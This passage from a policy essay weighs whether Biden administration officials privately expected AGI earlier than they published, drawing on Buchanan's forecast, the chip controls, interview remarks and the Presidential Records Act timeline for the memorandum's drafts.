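The remaining possibility is that officials expected more than they were prepared to publish. The best evidence for this is Buchanan's March 2025 forecast that something like AGI was quite likely within about four years. He had also helped devise the 2022 chip controls, and according to CSIS, the importance of frontier AI was a "mostly unstated (at least publicly)" reason for them.

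Buchanan described that case more fully to ChinaTalk. He said the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that officials had justified them with nuclear weapons and code-breaking before even considering very powerful AI. An official with several good reasons for a policy gains little by publishing the most disputed one. He also said he had arrived at the White House in 2021 with hypotheses he thought were sound but "couldn't prove to anyone".

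Officials who wanted agencies to move quickly had a further reason not to mention AGI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told ChinaTalk that people in the defence establishment excused their passivity partly by saying that AGI would change everything anyway. He compared this to the belief that nuclear weapons had made such strong conventional forces unnecessary. If he was right, a presidential memorandum that predicted AGI might have encouraged some officials to wait for it. But Collins, who knew how agencies had responded during the drafting, told Danzig that he had more often found people thinking too small. In that case, a bold sentence from the president might have helped.

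The hypotheses that Buchanan said he held in 2021 were also less dramatic than AGI. He expected AI to affect hacking and the rivalry with China, and to keep improving as companies used more computing power. Biden published a version of all these expectations in 2024. The administration could have kept private only a date for something like AGI, and there is no evidence that anyone but Buchanan had such a date in mind.

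This explanation fits Sullivan worst. If he had wanted to hide an expectation of rapid progress, he probably would not have told a room full of officers that some experts expected it within the decade. The explanation also doesn't account for why Raimondo, whose department worked most closely with the AI companies, spoke openly of replacing the human mind.

Early drafts of the memorandum and the agencies' comments on them would show whether anyone proposed a forecast and who took it out. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request Biden's White House records from January 2030, five years after he left office. He can keep some kinds of records closed for up to twelve years, including classified material and confidential advice from his staff, and much of the drafting history probably falls into those two categories.
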